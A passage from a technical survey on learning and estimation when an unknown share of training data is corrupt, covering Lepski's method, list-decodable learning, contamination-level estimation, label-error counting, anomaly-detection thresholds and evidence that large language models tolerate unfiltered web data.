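The method can't run without a numerical value for f(β). Theorems about robust algorithms usually give f only up to an unspecified constant, which isn't enough for step 3. If the user's f is too small, the comparison may reject good answers, and the proof no longer holds. If f is three times too large, the error bound is too. For a neural spam filter, for example, there is usually no f, only a measured curve for the kinds of contamination that people have tested.

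Sometimes f depends on the quantity one wants to estimate, but this is easier to get around. Jain and colleagues discuss a network in which some nodes are corrupt and one wants to estimate the probability p that two honest nodes are connected. The error bound contains p, so they run the algorithm once at β_max to get a rough value of p, use that to calculate f, and then apply the method as before.

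The problem is harder when a second quantity is also unknown. Suppose a firm wants the average lateness of its deliveries, and its records show 90% on time and 10% 21 days late. The average is 2.1 days if all the records are right, but 0 if every delivery was on time and the 10% are errors, and both cases produce identical data.

When the clean data has standard deviation σ, the best possible error is of order σ√ε. This is 0 in both cases, because ε is 0 in the first and σ is 0 in the second, where every true value is the same. A method would therefore have to return both 2.1 and 0 at once, which is impossible. Even if an extra error of a full day were allowed, the answer would have to be at least 1.1 in the first case and at most 1 in the second.

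The firm can manage if only one of ε and σ is unknown. If it knows ε, it can trim that share from each end. If it knows σ, it can keep removing the point farthest from the mean until the spread of the rest is about what it should be. With both unknown, Lepski's method has no way to order the runs. It relies on every run above β* being valid, so that comparing runs can reveal the invalid ones. But a run set for more noise and less contamination is neither above nor below one set for the opposite, and if the two disagree, there is no way to tell which is right.

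This impossibility applies when the clean data can have any shape. *A spectral least-squares-type method for heavy-tailed corrupted regression with unknown covariance* (2022) deals with one unknown at a time, in this case the noise, using a geometric grid of noise levels, and gets within a factor of 3. More assumptions about the data can remove the problem. *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (2024) assumes that the clean readings are normal and the bad ones are normal with shifted centres, and uses Lepski's method to reach the best possible rate without knowing the contamination level or the variance. *Efficient Multivariate Robust Mean Estimation Under Mean-Shift Contamination* (2025) applies Lepski's method to a similar model with many measurements per point, for any unknown level that stays a fixed distance below 50%.

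The method also returns only an estimate, without a valid confidence interval, as *Confidence Intervals for Linear Models with Arbitrary Noise Contamination* (2025) points out. A later section explains why producing a valid interval is much harder.

### Regression, whole distributions and neural networks

Jain and colleagues proved their result for estimation, which means recovering a distribution or some numbers that describe it. They left open whether it extends to regression, where one predicts a response, such as a house price, from several inputs such as floor area and age.

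Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response*, give a partial answer. They study data in which the inputs are clean and only the responses may be corrupt. A data point with a large input is then especially informative, because a given change in a weight moves the predicted response further and stands out more against the corruption. Their best estimator concentrates on large inputs, and how large they should be depends on ε. When ε is unknown, Lepski's method chooses the cutoff and the error rate stays the same. That rate is

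σ(√(p/n) + ε/√(log(nε²/p + e)))

for n data points, p inputs and noise σ, where e is the constant 2.718. Surprisingly, the error goes to zero as the data grows, even if ε stays at 10%. It does so very slowly, though. With 10% contamination and 10,000 data points per input, the logarithm makes the second term only about 2.2 times smaller than plain ε, and with a million points per input about 3 times smaller.

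The estimator has to search every direction in input space, which is infeasible when there are many input variables. Median regression, which picks the weights with the smallest total absolute error, is fast and doesn't use ε. Its error is of order σ(√(p/n) + ε). Diakonikolas and colleagues also present strong evidence that no fast algorithm can do better than order σε once data is plentiful. In this setting, a user with realistic computing power seems to lose nothing by not knowing the level. All this depends on clean inputs, because if the bad points can have arbitrary inputs as well, the error of median regression has no limit, even with a single input variable.

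Another extension, *Distribution Learnability and Robustness* (Ben-David, Bie and colleagues, 2024), covers learning a whole distribution. For any family of distributions that can be learned from clean data, it gives a learner that tolerates Huber's contamination without knowing ε. The learner's error is at most 2ε plus an amount that shrinks with more data. Error here is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

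Their learner splits the data into two parts. It trains a candidate on every possible subset of the first part, so at least one candidate comes from clean points alone. It then tests the candidates on the second part. For each pair of candidates, it takes the set of values to which the first gives more probability than the second, and checks how well every candidate predicts the share of points in that set. It picks the candidate whose largest prediction error is smallest. Contamination can change each share by at most ε, so it can make the clean candidate look worse by up to ε and the chosen one look better by up to ε, which gives the 2ε in the error bound. The textbook chapter *Introduction to Robust Statistics* shows that no learner can get much below an error of order ε even when it has the true level, so there is little room for improvement.

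This selection step, unlike the one in Lepski's method, doesn't need f. But the learner is purely theoretical. To reduce the extra error to 0.1, the proof uses more than 40,000 points in the first part, and therefore more than 2^40,000 subsets.

The result also fails when the adversary can delete data, for much the same reason as in the first section's example of the repeated value. Ben-David and colleagues construct a family of distributions, each identified by one rare value that an adversary can remove. They show that a learner given the exact contamination level would also fail, so the failure comes from the deletion and not from the missing ε.

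This theory applies less directly to neural networks. In *Provably robust learning of regression neural networks using β-divergences*, Ghosh and Jana (2026) change the training loss to give less weight to data points that are less probable under the current model. With normal noise and the tuning parameter β set to 0.5, a point one standard deviation from its prediction keeps 78% of its weight, and a point four standard deviations away keeps 2%. Here β is not an assumed contamination level. They prove a breakdown point of 50% for every β above 0 and up to 1, while ordinary training, which corresponds to β = 0, has a breakdown point of zero.

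The user of this method doesn't have to bound ε but does have to choose the tuning parameter, and a higher setting makes the method more robust but somewhat less precise on clean data. The breakdown result holds in the limit of unlimited data, for the best possible fit and most realistic kinds of contamination, but training may stop at a worse fit. As the median showed, a breakdown point of 50% doesn't determine how quickly the error grows as contamination rises toward 50%.

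### When more than half the data is bad

Lepski's method assumes the true contamination level is on its grid of candidate levels, which ends below 50%. Above 50%, no method is guaranteed to return a single good answer, because we can't tell from the data which part is real.

Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, use list-decodable learning, an idea that dates from 2008. The learner returns a short list of answers instead of a single one, at least one of which is guaranteed to be close to the truth. If α = 1 − ε is the share of clean data, and the data have standard deviation at most σ in every direction, their algorithm returns on the order of 1/α possible means, and the best of them has an error of at most order σ√(log(2/α)/α).

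The list can be short because the adversary has only a limited amount of data. Suppose 20% of the data is clean and normal. A candidate mean is plausible only if it has as much data around it as a clean 20% would produce. If the plausible candidates are far apart, each needs at least half of its 20%, or 10% of the whole dataset, to itself, so there can be at most ten. Bad data close to the clean data can't create a separate candidate, but it also can't shift the correct one by much.

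To choose from the list, the user needs some points that are known to be clean. Charikar and colleagues point out that a list of m answers requires only on the order of log m such points. For instance, a firm that retrains its predictor on mostly bad data could get a list of ten candidate predictors and test each on a small set of cases that an expert has checked.

The error grows as the clean share α shrinks, at a rate that depends on the distribution of the clean data. If we know only that its variance is bounded, the best possible error is of order 1/√α (*List-Decodable Mean Estimation via Iterative Multi-Filtering*, 2020). For normally distributed clean data, it is of order √(log(1/α)), as long as the list isn't much longer than 1/α. With 1% clean data, these errors are 10 and 2.1 standard deviations, leaving out constants.

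A longer list can do better. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (Chen, Compton and colleagues, 2025) shows that for normal data, a list of about exp(log²(1/α)/r²) candidates is enough to reach any error r, and that no method can do this with a substantially shorter list. If a quarter of the data is clean, and constants are again left out, that means about 7 candidates for an error of 1, about 2,200 for 0.5, and more than 20 trillion for 0.25. The number of trusted points needed to choose among the candidates grows much more slowly. For an error of 0.5 it is about 31, whatever the number of measurements per point, whereas using trusted points alone would take about 40,000 with 10,000 measurements per point. However, the amount of untrusted data that the paper's fast algorithm needs grows exponentially with the length of the list. So far the result shows only what is possible in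 principle.

Standard algorithms for list-decodable learning also assume a contamination level, because they need α, the fraction of good data, as an input. *Robust Mixture Learning when Outliers Overwhelm Small Groups* (Dmitriev, Buhai et al., 2024) aims to find the mean of every group in a dataset, even when some groups are smaller than the share of bad data. It replaces α with a lower bound on group size, so the user specifies only the size of the smallest group worth finding.

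Suppose three well-separated groups make up 50%, 30% and 10% of the data, the remaining 10% is bad, and the user sets the lower bound on group size at 1%. Earlier algorithms would treat every group as if it might be that small, with an error of about 2.1 standard deviations for each, leaving out constants. The new algorithm estimates each group's size from the data, and its error is about 0.5 for the 30% group and 0.8 for the 10% group. The low bound adds about ten extra candidates to the list, whereas a bound of 5% would add about two. With a bound of 15%, the algorithm could miss the smallest group.

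## Estimating the contamination level and correcting for it

Lepski's method gives a good answer without estimating how much of the data is bad, but some decisions depend on that number. The operator of an alarm system has to choose how many records to flag, and a firm that buys labels has to decide whether to send a batch back. Other researchers therefore prefer to estimate ε, find the bad points, and train on the rest. The data alone don't determine ε, so every such estimator relies on an assumption about what bad data looks like.

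### What the data can determine

Suppose that we know the clean distribution P exactly, and that the training data follows Huber's mixture F = (1 − ε)P + εQ. We can ask how much of P we could take out of F before some probability became negative. This largest removable share, written κ(F|P), is the smallest value that the ratio of the two densities, f(x)/p(x), takes anywhere. *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (2023) gives a formula for it, which in the notation used here is

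κ(F|P) = (1 − ε) + ε·κ(Q|P)

The last term can't be negative, so the clean share is at most κ(F|P) and the contamination level ε is at least 1 − κ(F|P). Even with unlimited data and a known P, we only get a lower bound on ε.

Tukey's mixture from the second section shows how loose the bound can be. Its bad points follow a normal distribution with three times the standard deviation of the clean one. The ratio q(x)/p(x) is ⅓·exp(4x²/9), which has its minimum of ⅓ at x = 0. So κ(Q|P) is ⅓, and 10% contamination looks like 6.7%. More data won't help, because the bad distribution is itself a mixture in which the clean distribution has a weight of one third.

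This may not matter for training a predictor, since that third does no harm, but someone who wants to know how many records are wrong will get too low a number. *Nonparametric semi-supervised learning of class proportions* (2016) takes a similar approach and makes the proportion unique by choosing one extreme decomposition by convention.

The usual way to turn the bound into an estimate is to assume irreducibility, meaning that κ(Q|P) = 0, so no part of the bad data is distributed like the clean data. Then ε = 1 − κ(F|P). Estimating κ(F|P) from one sample of F and one of P is called mixture proportion estimation (*Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (2013)). This is simplest when there is a region that bad data never enters, known as an anchor set. If 20% of a clean sample falls in the region but only 18% of the training data does, then 18/20, or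 90%, of the training data is clean. *Mixture Proportion Estimation via Kernel Embedding of Distributions* (2016) uses a smooth function in place of the region, so nobody has to find the region by hand.

Nobody can check irreducibility from the data, and *Identifiability and Estimation for Unlabeled Finite Mixtures under Marginal Independence* (2026) treats it and the anchor conditions as assumptions about hidden components. Under stronger assumptions about shape, the data does determine the contamination level. *Parameter recovery in two-component contamination mixtures* (2016) proves this, for both the level and the shift, when the clean density is known and the density of the bad data is a shifted copy of it.

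A clean sample is also unnecessary if one assumes a model for the clean data. *Generalised Robust Bayes for Joint Inference of Model and Contamination* (2026) estimates ε together with the model's parameters. In the simplest setting, it compares the model's average density at the data points with its average density at points drawn from the model. Suppose the model is the standard normal and 10% of the points are bad. If the bad points all lie at 10, the estimate is 10%. If they all lie at 2, it is 8.1%, and if they all lie at 1, it is 1.4%.

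Four assumptions cover most practical methods:

| Assumption | What must be true | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducibility | No part of the bad data is distributed like the clean data | Typing errors that happen to give plausible values |
| Separable anomaly scores | Bad records form groups of their own with high scores | An intruder who imitates normal operation |
| Class-conditional label noise | The chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class | Labellers who make most of their mistakes on blurry pictures |
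| A trusted sample | Some data is known to be clean and resembles future cases | A reference set from two years ago |

### Setting the alarm threshold in anomaly detection

Most anomaly detectors give each record a score, and the user chooses the threshold above which a score raises an alarm. A common rule is to set the threshold so that the share of records flagged matches the share believed to be anomalous, called the contamination factor. Suppose 200 of 10,000 records are anomalies. A user who assumes 5% will get 500 alarms, at least 300 of them false, and one who assumes 1% will get 100 alarms and miss at least half the anomalies.

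Perini, Bürkner and Klami (2023), in *Estimating the Contamination Factor's Distribution in Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, introduced a method called γGMM that estimates this share from unlabelled data. It returns a probability distribution over possible values, in four steps:

1. Run ten different anomaly detectors on the data, so that each record becomes a list of ten scores, and rescale the scores to make them comparable.
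2. Fit a mixture of normal distributions to these lists. The number of groups depends on the data, and the method assumes that each group is either entirely normal or entirely anomalous.
3. Rank the groups from most to least extreme. A group can be anomalous only if every group ranked above it is. The user answers two questions to set the probabilities: how likely is it that there are no anomalies, and how likely is it that more than 15% of the data is anomalous? The default answer to both is 1%.
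4. For each number k, combine the probability that exactly the top k groups are anomalous with the share of the data in those groups.

For example, suppose the most extreme group contains 2% of the records and the next contains 3%. If there is a 1% chance that neither group is anomalous, a 60% chance that only the most extreme one is, and a 39% chance that both are, the average estimate of the contamination level is 0.6 × 2% + 0.39 × 5%, or about 3.2%.

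On 20 benchmark datasets and two sets of wind-turbine records in which the anomaly was ice on the blades, γGMM's estimate was off by 2.6 percentage points on average, against 3.3 for the best of 21 rival rules. However, if only 3% of the records are anomalous, an error of 2.6 points is almost as large as the share being estimated. The method's uncertainty ranges contained the true value about as often as they should, to within ten percentage points. Using the estimate in place of the true share lowered the best detectors' F1 scores by about 12%, against 13% for the next best rule. In a quarter of cases, the detectors did better with the estimate than with the true share, because they had ranked some records wrongly.

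These results come from data in which anomalies are rare, and γGMM depends on that. It caps the estimate at about 25%. If it can't reconcile the data with the user's answer to the 15% question after 100 attempts, it sets the estimate to zero. Perini and colleagues rarely ran into this problem, but γGMM could give an estimate of zero for a plant whose archive has filled up with attack records.

### Inferring which points are bad during training

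Other methods estimate ε as a by-product of training. *Adaptive Robust Learning using Latent Bernoulli Variables* (Karakulev, Zachariah and Singh, 2024) assigns each training point a hidden binary variable for whether the point is clean. Its method, RLVI, alternates between estimating each point's probability of being clean, π, from how well the current model fits it, and retraining the model with each point weighted by its π. The estimate of ε is one minus the average π.

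For a point with loss ℓ, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the observed data, the formula is

π = 1 / (1 + (ε/(1 − ε))·e^ℓ)

When ε is 10%, a point that the model fits perfectly has π = 90%. A point whose label has probability 11% under the model (ℓ = 2.2) has π = 50%, and one whose label has probability 0.7% (ℓ = 5) has π = 6%.

The formula is Bayes' rule under the assumption that corruption produces whatever label was observed with probability 1. No real process could do that for every label at once. Under this assumption, the quantity that RLVI minimises is smallest when every π is zero and the whole dataset counts as corrupt, because a classifier's loss is never negative. Good results with classifiers therefore depend on stopping the updates before they reach that point. The inferred ε is useful for training, but reporting it as a measurement would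 be risky.

Memorisation causes the opposite problem. A large neural network eventually learns even its wrong labels, and all the losses fall toward zero. Every π then equals 1 − ε, whatever ε is, so the data can no longer be used to estimate the contamination level and every point has the same weight. Karakulev and colleagues therefore monitor accuracy on a held-out set, which may itself contain wrong labels. Once that accuracy drops, they discard the points with the lowest π, aiming to keep no more than 5% of the corrupt ones.

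The method was tested on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, after the training labels were deliberately corrupted. Under "pairflip" noise, every mislabeled image in a category gets the same wrong label. Under "asymmetric" noise, mislabeled images get the label of a similar category. JoCoR, a rival method that trains two networks together, was given the true noise level.

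| Training method | Pairflip, 20% wrong | Pairflip, 45% wrong | Asymmetric, 20% wrong | Asymmetric, 45% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 81.1% | 52.3% | 87.3% | 75.0% |
| JoCoR, told the level | 89.3% | 72.5% | 90.6% | 76.9% |
| RLVI, not told the level | 92.2% | 89.1% | 91.7% | 77.0% |

With pairflip noise, RLVI's accuracy on clean test images falls by three points between 20% and 45% contamination, while that of ordinary training falls by 29. With asymmetric noise, RLVI loses almost 15 points and ends up only two points ahead of ordinary training. So the same method can degrade slowly or quickly at the same contamination levels, depending on which labels are wrong. RLVI adds about 20% to training time, while JoCoR doubles it.

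In another experiment, the contamination level varied from batch to batch. The task was to tell from smartphone motion sensor data whether a person was resting or active. In each batch of 100 training examples, the team flipped between 0% and 30% of the "active" labels, most often around 10%. RLVI stayed ahead of both ordinary training and a robust method whose assumed contamination level was set to 30%. Only the noise changed in this test, not the relationship between movement and activity.

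### Counting wrong labels

If the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class, we can sometimes work out the error rates without any clean data. Suppose 10% of the mail labelled "spam" is normal, and 5% of the mail labelled "normal" is spam. Then at most 0.10/0.95, or 10.5%, of the "spam" pile could be mail distributed like the "normal" pile, and at most 0.05/0.90, or 5.6%, of the "normal" pile could be mail distributed like the "spam" pile. We can estimate both limits from the two piles and solve for the error rates, which gives back 10% and 5%. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) develops this approach, which needs irreducibility in both directions, meaning that some spam must look like no normal mail and some normal mail like no spam.

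Confident learning is a more common tool and works with any classifier that outputs probabilities. The user splits the data into, say, four parts and predicts each part with a model trained on the other three. For each class, the method averages the probability the model gives that class over the examples with that label. An example labelled "cat" then counts as a probable dog if its probability of being a dog exceeds the average for dogs. Counting these cases gives a table of given labels against likely true classes, from which the user can estimate the share of wrong labels. Curtis Northcutt and colleagues used this method in 2021 to estimate that an average of 3.3% of labels in widely used benchmarks are wrong, a figure cited in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026).

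Confident learning does well on datasets whose wrong labels are already known. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, ran it on 11 such image datasets, some with mistakes by human annotators and some with artificial errors. On average, the number of wrong labels it found was 93% of the true number. But it also flagged 4.6% of the labels in a clean version of CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories.

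It did much worse on RVL-CDIP, a benchmark of 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against American tobacco companies. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, reviewed all the pages and found that about 10.5% of the labels were wrong, from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters. In the test set they found 11.8%, and confident learning's estimates for the same set were between 2.0% and 6.0%. The best reported model disagrees with the benchmark's labels on only 1.2% of test pages, so models have evidently learned to reproduce many of the errors. That would explain the low estimates, since a model that has learned a systematic mistake doesn't find it surprising. (The original release never defined its 16 categories, so Larson and Leach had to write the definitions themselves. As with the missing objects in COCO, ε depends partly on the rules.)

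Memorisation makes the problem worse for anyone who has only the finished model. Li and colleagues propose a test for this situation. For each training example, they calculate the gradient, which measures how the example's loss changes with each of the network's weights, and keep only its direction. Memorising a label shrinks the gradient but leaves much of its direction intact, because the model's confidence only scales it. They then give the example the label of the class whose average direction is closest to its own, and flag it if the new label fits better than the old one.

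| Training data | Labels really wrong | Model disagrees with label, early in training | Model disagrees with label, after full training | Li and colleagues' test, after full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 0% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10, combined human labels | 8.3% | 9.1% | 0.0% | 4.5% |
| CIFAR-10, worst human labels | 39.4% | 39.5% | 0.6% | 28.9% |
| CIFAR-100, clean | 0% | 8.8% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
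| CIFAR-100, human labels | 41.3% | 42.0% | 0.0% | 19.2% |

Early in training, counting disagreements works well on CIFAR-10. On clean CIFAR-100 it gives an estimate of 8.8% because the model hasn't learned the task yet, and a firm relying on it might reject a good batch of labels. The gradient test rarely flags correct labels but misses many errors, particularly plausible ones. On the human-labelled version of CIFAR-100, it caught 28% of the errors that confused related categories and 54% of the others. Its estimate is therefore a lower bound, like 1 − κ in the theory. Retraining without the flagged examples still raised test accuracy by 11.5 points on average across 22 noisy settings.

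Label error rates can also change after they are estimated. In *Online Multi-Label Classification under Noisy and Changing Label Distribution*, Zou, Hu and colleagues (2024) built a classifier for data streams that detects changes in the true labels but treats the error rates as known and constant. A later section covers contamination levels that change over time.

### Using a small set of trusted data

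The most direct way to estimate ε is to have an expert check a random sample of the data, as in the second section. If 12 of 200 checked points are bad, the estimate is 6%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 10%. This assumes nothing about the bad data, only that the expert is right. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* describes a way to reduce the work by sending the expert the records whose correction would be most informative about the final score. The resulting interval stays valid whenever the expert stops, even if the predictions that guide the checks are poor.

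Trusted data can also show where the contamination is. Training data often comes from many sources, such as labellers, websites or hospitals, and some are worse than others. Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, compare each source with a small trusted reference set. They define the discrepancy of a source as the largest difference, over all the predictors under consideration, between a predictor's average loss on the source and on the reference set. If some predictor does well on one and badly on the other, the source is suspect.

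The method then chooses a weight αᵢ for each source, with the weights adding up to 1, to minimise

Σ αᵢdᵢ + λ√(Σ αᵢ²/mᵢ)

where dᵢ is the discrepancy of source i and mᵢ is its number of data points. The first term favours sources that resemble the reference set. The second favours spreading the weight over many data points, which reduces random error. The constant λ sets the balance between them, and the user tunes it on the trusted data.

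Suppose the reference set has 100 points and two outside sources have 1,000 each, with discrepancies of 0.05 and 0.4. With λ = 1, the reference set gets about 25% of the weight, the better source gets 75%, and the worse one gets none. If the better source had no discrepancy, it would get 91%.

Konstantinov and Lampert tested this on recognising attributes such as "black" in photographs of animals. They split the training images into 60 groups of 500, trusted one group, and corrupted up to all 59 others in six ways, such as shuffling the labels or blurring the pictures. With 85 attributes and six kinds of corruption, this gives 510 comparisons for each number of corrupted groups.

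| Corrupted groups, out of 59 | Clearly better than using the trusted group alone | Clearly better than using all the data equally |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 505 of 510 | 115 of 510 |
| 30 | 487 | 370 |
| 50 | 442 | 468 |
| 55 | 325 | 479 |
| 59 | 0 | 484 |

The method was never clearly worse than either alternative. Its accuracy declines toward that of a model trained on the trusted group alone, a floor that contamination in the other groups cannot lower. Methods that take a median across sources broke down once more than half of the sources were bad. On Amazon product reviews, where the "bad" sources were reviews of other products, the gain was small. The error rate was 28.9%, compared with 30.1% for the trusted reviews alone and 31.2% for all the data.

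This approach only works when contamination is concentrated in some sources. If every labeller gets one label in ten wrong, all the discrepancies will be about the same and the weights can't remove the errors.

### What a wrong value costs

In *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*, Anderson and Phillips (2025) tested how much it matters in practice if the assumed contamination level β is wrong. They fixed the true level at 20% and varied β from 1% to 46% in four settings with simulated data.

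The performance of most methods barely changed with β. An algorithm that uses gradient descent to find weights for the points got worse when β was below 20% but not when it was above. Two other methods got worse as β grew in two of the four settings, until they did worse than the plain mean. These were the trimmed mean, applied to each column separately, and a similar method that discards the points farthest from a first estimate.

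This result is reassuring, but it may not carry over to other settings because it relies on a modified variance cutoff. The cutoff in the fast algorithm from the previous section normally depends on β. Anderson and Phillips replaced it with one that depends on the size of the dataset, because they had about as many measurements per point as points, and such data has a large variance in some direction even when it is clean. For 500 points with 500 measurements each, the new cutoff is about 6, whatever β is. The usual formula would give 1.1 for β = 1% and 2.0 for β = 20%. Both are too low here, and the original algorithm kept deleting points until almost none were left. A bad cutoff did far more harm in this setting than a bad β. In a test with 10% contamination and the correct β, the original algorithm's error was 13.5, compared with 2.5 for the plain mean and 1.1 for the modified version.

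The contamination level also mattered on real data. Anderson and Phillips estimated the average of a word's representations in language models after mixing in some examples where the word had a different meaning. Their best algorithm worked well on this data only with an extra rule that stops it after it removes a share 2β of the data. If the true level is 20% and the assumed level β is 5%, the algorithm stops after removing about 10% of the data and leaves at least half of the bad points. In the simulated tests, this version performed worse when β was too low.

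Setting the level too high can also hurt neural networks. Karakulev and colleagues trained image classifiers on Food-101, a set of food photographs with naturally occurring label errors at an unknown rate. Four competing methods that needed an assumed level did better when it was set to 3% than to 20%.

### Results on machine-monitoring data

Industrial monitoring is a good test for these methods because faults often go unrecorded and end up in the "normal" data. *Robust Anomaly Detection Under Contaminated Data* (Donné, Davis and colleagues, presented at a 2026 conference of the Prognostics and Health Management Society) compared nine detectors on data from computer servers, truck air-pressure systems, ship engines and bearings that ran until they failed. No detector was best on all four datasets.

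They also raised the contamination level step by step on the truck and server data. The table gives four detectors' scores in an initial comparison and the change in each score as contamination rose. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if the detector ranks every anomaly above every normal record.

| Detector | Trucks: score | Trucks: change from 1.7% to 46% contamination | Servers: score | Servers: change from 4.5% to 61% contamination |
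|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, with no protection | 0.41 | −55% | 0.46 | −29% |
| Isolation forest | 0.37 | −14% | 0.42 | −50% |
| Autoencoder with repeated removal of suspicious records | 0.51 | +9% | 0.51 | −25% |
| Detector given labels for 5% of the clean data | 0.62 | −51% | 0.30 | −50% |

An autoencoder learns to compress and reconstruct normal records, and flags those it reconstructs badly as anomalies. Removing the most suspicious records and retraining several times made it the most robust of the four on both datasets. The detector with some clean labels had the highest average score over three of the datasets, but its lead came entirely from the truck data, where the same detector without labels scored 0.07. The labels didn't help on the server data.

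The changes in the table probably overstate the effect of contamination. Donné and colleagues raised the level by deleting normal records, so going from 1.7% to 46% on the truck data meant deleting 98% of them. A detector could get worse because it had little normal data left to learn from. The initial scores may also be optimistic, since the team used labelled data to tune each detector's settings. For the method that removes suspicious records, these included the percentage of records to treat as anomalies, between 2% and 20%, which a factory without labels would have to guess. However, the team kept these settings fixed while contamination rose to 46%, and the method's score on the truck data still held up.

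Its main drawback is computing time. On the server data, the repeated removal took 156 seconds and a version that reweights records instead took 607 seconds, while the isolation forest took less than one second.

The damage also varied widely between servers with the same contamination level. It tended to be worse where the anomalies were more spread out, perhaps because scattered anomalies distort more of what the autoencoder learns as normal. But the correlation was only 0.40, so most of the difference between servers remains unexplained.

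## Relying on large models and more data to absorb corruption

Some researchers who train large language models argue that ordinary bad data needs no special treatment. By ordinary they mean spam, garbled text and random mistakes that nobody aimed at the model. A large enough model, with enough good data alongside the bad, learns to keep the two apart, and random errors cancel out. If this is right, nobody needs to know the contamination level. (The argument doesn't cover backdoors, behaviours that an attacker plants to appear only when a particular trigger is present.)

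A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text before it. Its loss is the log loss from the previous section, averaged over all tokens, and perplexity is e raised to that loss. A model with a perplexity of 20 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

### Training on the unfiltered web

Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, usually starts from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Developers filter out most of it, which resembles taking a trimmed mean with a very high trimming level. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested whether filtering is necessary. They made five filtered versions of a random sample of 670 million tokens. The loosest filter, which only requires a page to contain a few common English words, kept 50% of the tokens, and the strictest,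 a full pipeline called DCLM-Baseline, kept 2.1%. They trained models of many sizes for many lengths of time on each version and compared the lowest loss each could reach.

The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, never performed as well when trained on the unfiltered sample as when trained on four of the five filtered ones. Models with at least 330 million parameters performed best when trained on the unfiltered sample, provided they were trained long enough. Mohri and colleagues conclude that "with enough compute, the best data filter is no data filter".

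The unfiltered sample's win doesn't prove that the discarded pages were harmless, because filters also throw away good text. The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, which a large model soon exhausts. When the team gave the strict filter 100 million tokens, the unfiltered sample still won with a large enough model. But comparing natural web pages with a subset of them can't separate the harm done by junk from the benefit of extra text.

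A second experiment did separate them. The team kept the 670 million tokens and added two kinds of junk. One was strings drawn at random from 10,000 invented words of three to eight letters. The other was more web pages, with the words of each page shuffled. At most, the shuffled pages were eight times the size of the original sample, a contamination level of 89%.

The 15-million-parameter model did worse with any amount of junk than with clean data alone, but the gap shrank as models grew. At 330 million parameters, models trained on every shuffled dataset except the largest outperformed the one trained on the clean sample after about 11 billion tokens, which means many passes over the same text. The model trained on the largest was still improving when training stopped at 100 billion tokens. With random strings, large models did roughly as well as with the clean sample, and adding 20% helped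 slightly.

Shuffled pages can help because they still contain information. If someone scrambles "The capital of France is Paris", the words "France" and "Paris" still appear together. Small models gain nothing from this, perhaps because shuffled text looks enough like real text to confuse them, whereas random strings are easy to distinguish from real text.

### Why larger models closed the gap

The team's explanation is that a large model can process junk with parts of itself that don't affect how it handles real text, and a small one has no room for that. They prove a version of this for a very simple model, which predicts several numbers at once from a linear formula of limited rank r. The rank is the number of independent patterns that the formula can hold. The data come from several tasks whose inputs don't overlap. If σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … measure how much each pattern contributes to the data,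 the lowest achievable error is

σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + … + noise

so the model loses exactly the patterns that it has no room for.

Suppose there are two unrelated tasks of equal difficulty, one clean and one junk. A model with room for one pattern learns whichever task is more common, because each task's contribution grows with its share of the data. It does perfectly on clean cases until junk reaches 50% of the data, and then fails on them. A model with room for two patterns learns both tasks, and its degradation curve is flat at every contamination level below 100%. In this example, whether performance collapses depends on the predictor's size. This assumes unlimited data and inputs that reveal which task they belong to.

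That last condition fails for some kinds of bad data. At the first token of a page, nothing yet shows whether the page is shuffled, and the advantage of the shuffled data disappeared there. Mohri and colleagues also expect a model of any size to learn "The capital of France is Copenhagen" if it reads the sentence often enough. To look for such errors, they searched Common Crawl for pages related to questions from a standard knowledge test and had another language model judge the pages. For astronomy questions, an average of 2.03 pages supported the right answer and 0.14 contradicted it. The other three subjects had ratios of at least twelve to one. This was a small check on four academic subjects, and the ratios may differ for contested topics.

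Their analysis of false statements also gives a condition for when filtering is worthwhile. It treats a large model's answer as a vote among similar training examples. If P is the share of those examples that are right, a filter lowers the loss by

−log(P + (1 − P)·w/c)

where w is the share of wrong examples that the filter keeps and c is the share of right ones. Suppose 90% of the statements about some fact are right, and a filter keeps half of the right ones and a tenth of the wrong ones. The right share rises to 97.8%. A filter that keeps 2% of both changes nothing, and one that removes right statements more readily than wrong ones does harm.

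The main practical objection is the amount of computation required. A model with a billion parameters needed about one pass over the 670-million-token sample before training on unfiltered text beat training on text filtered with RefinedWeb, a standard filter. It needed about three passes over 2 billion tokens and about ten over 10 billion. The team extrapolated to the 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl text in their source dataset and got about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. They put the largest training runs at about 5 × 10²⁶, some 2,000 times fewer, and cite a forecast of 10²⁹ by 2030. Until training runs are large enough, filtering the whole archive is still worthwhile. They also cite earlier work on models of images and text that reached a milder conclusion, that developers should filter less as their computing budget grows.

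### Random errors that a model can't recognise

Peng and Jin (2025), in *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, trained GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on about 9 billion tokens of web text. At random positions, they replaced the token that the model had to predict with one drawn from the whole vocabulary. They left the preceding text intact, so the model had no warning of the errors. They trained longer as errors increased, so that every model saw the same amount of correct text. With half of the targets wrong, the loss on clean text rose from 2.87 to 3.59.

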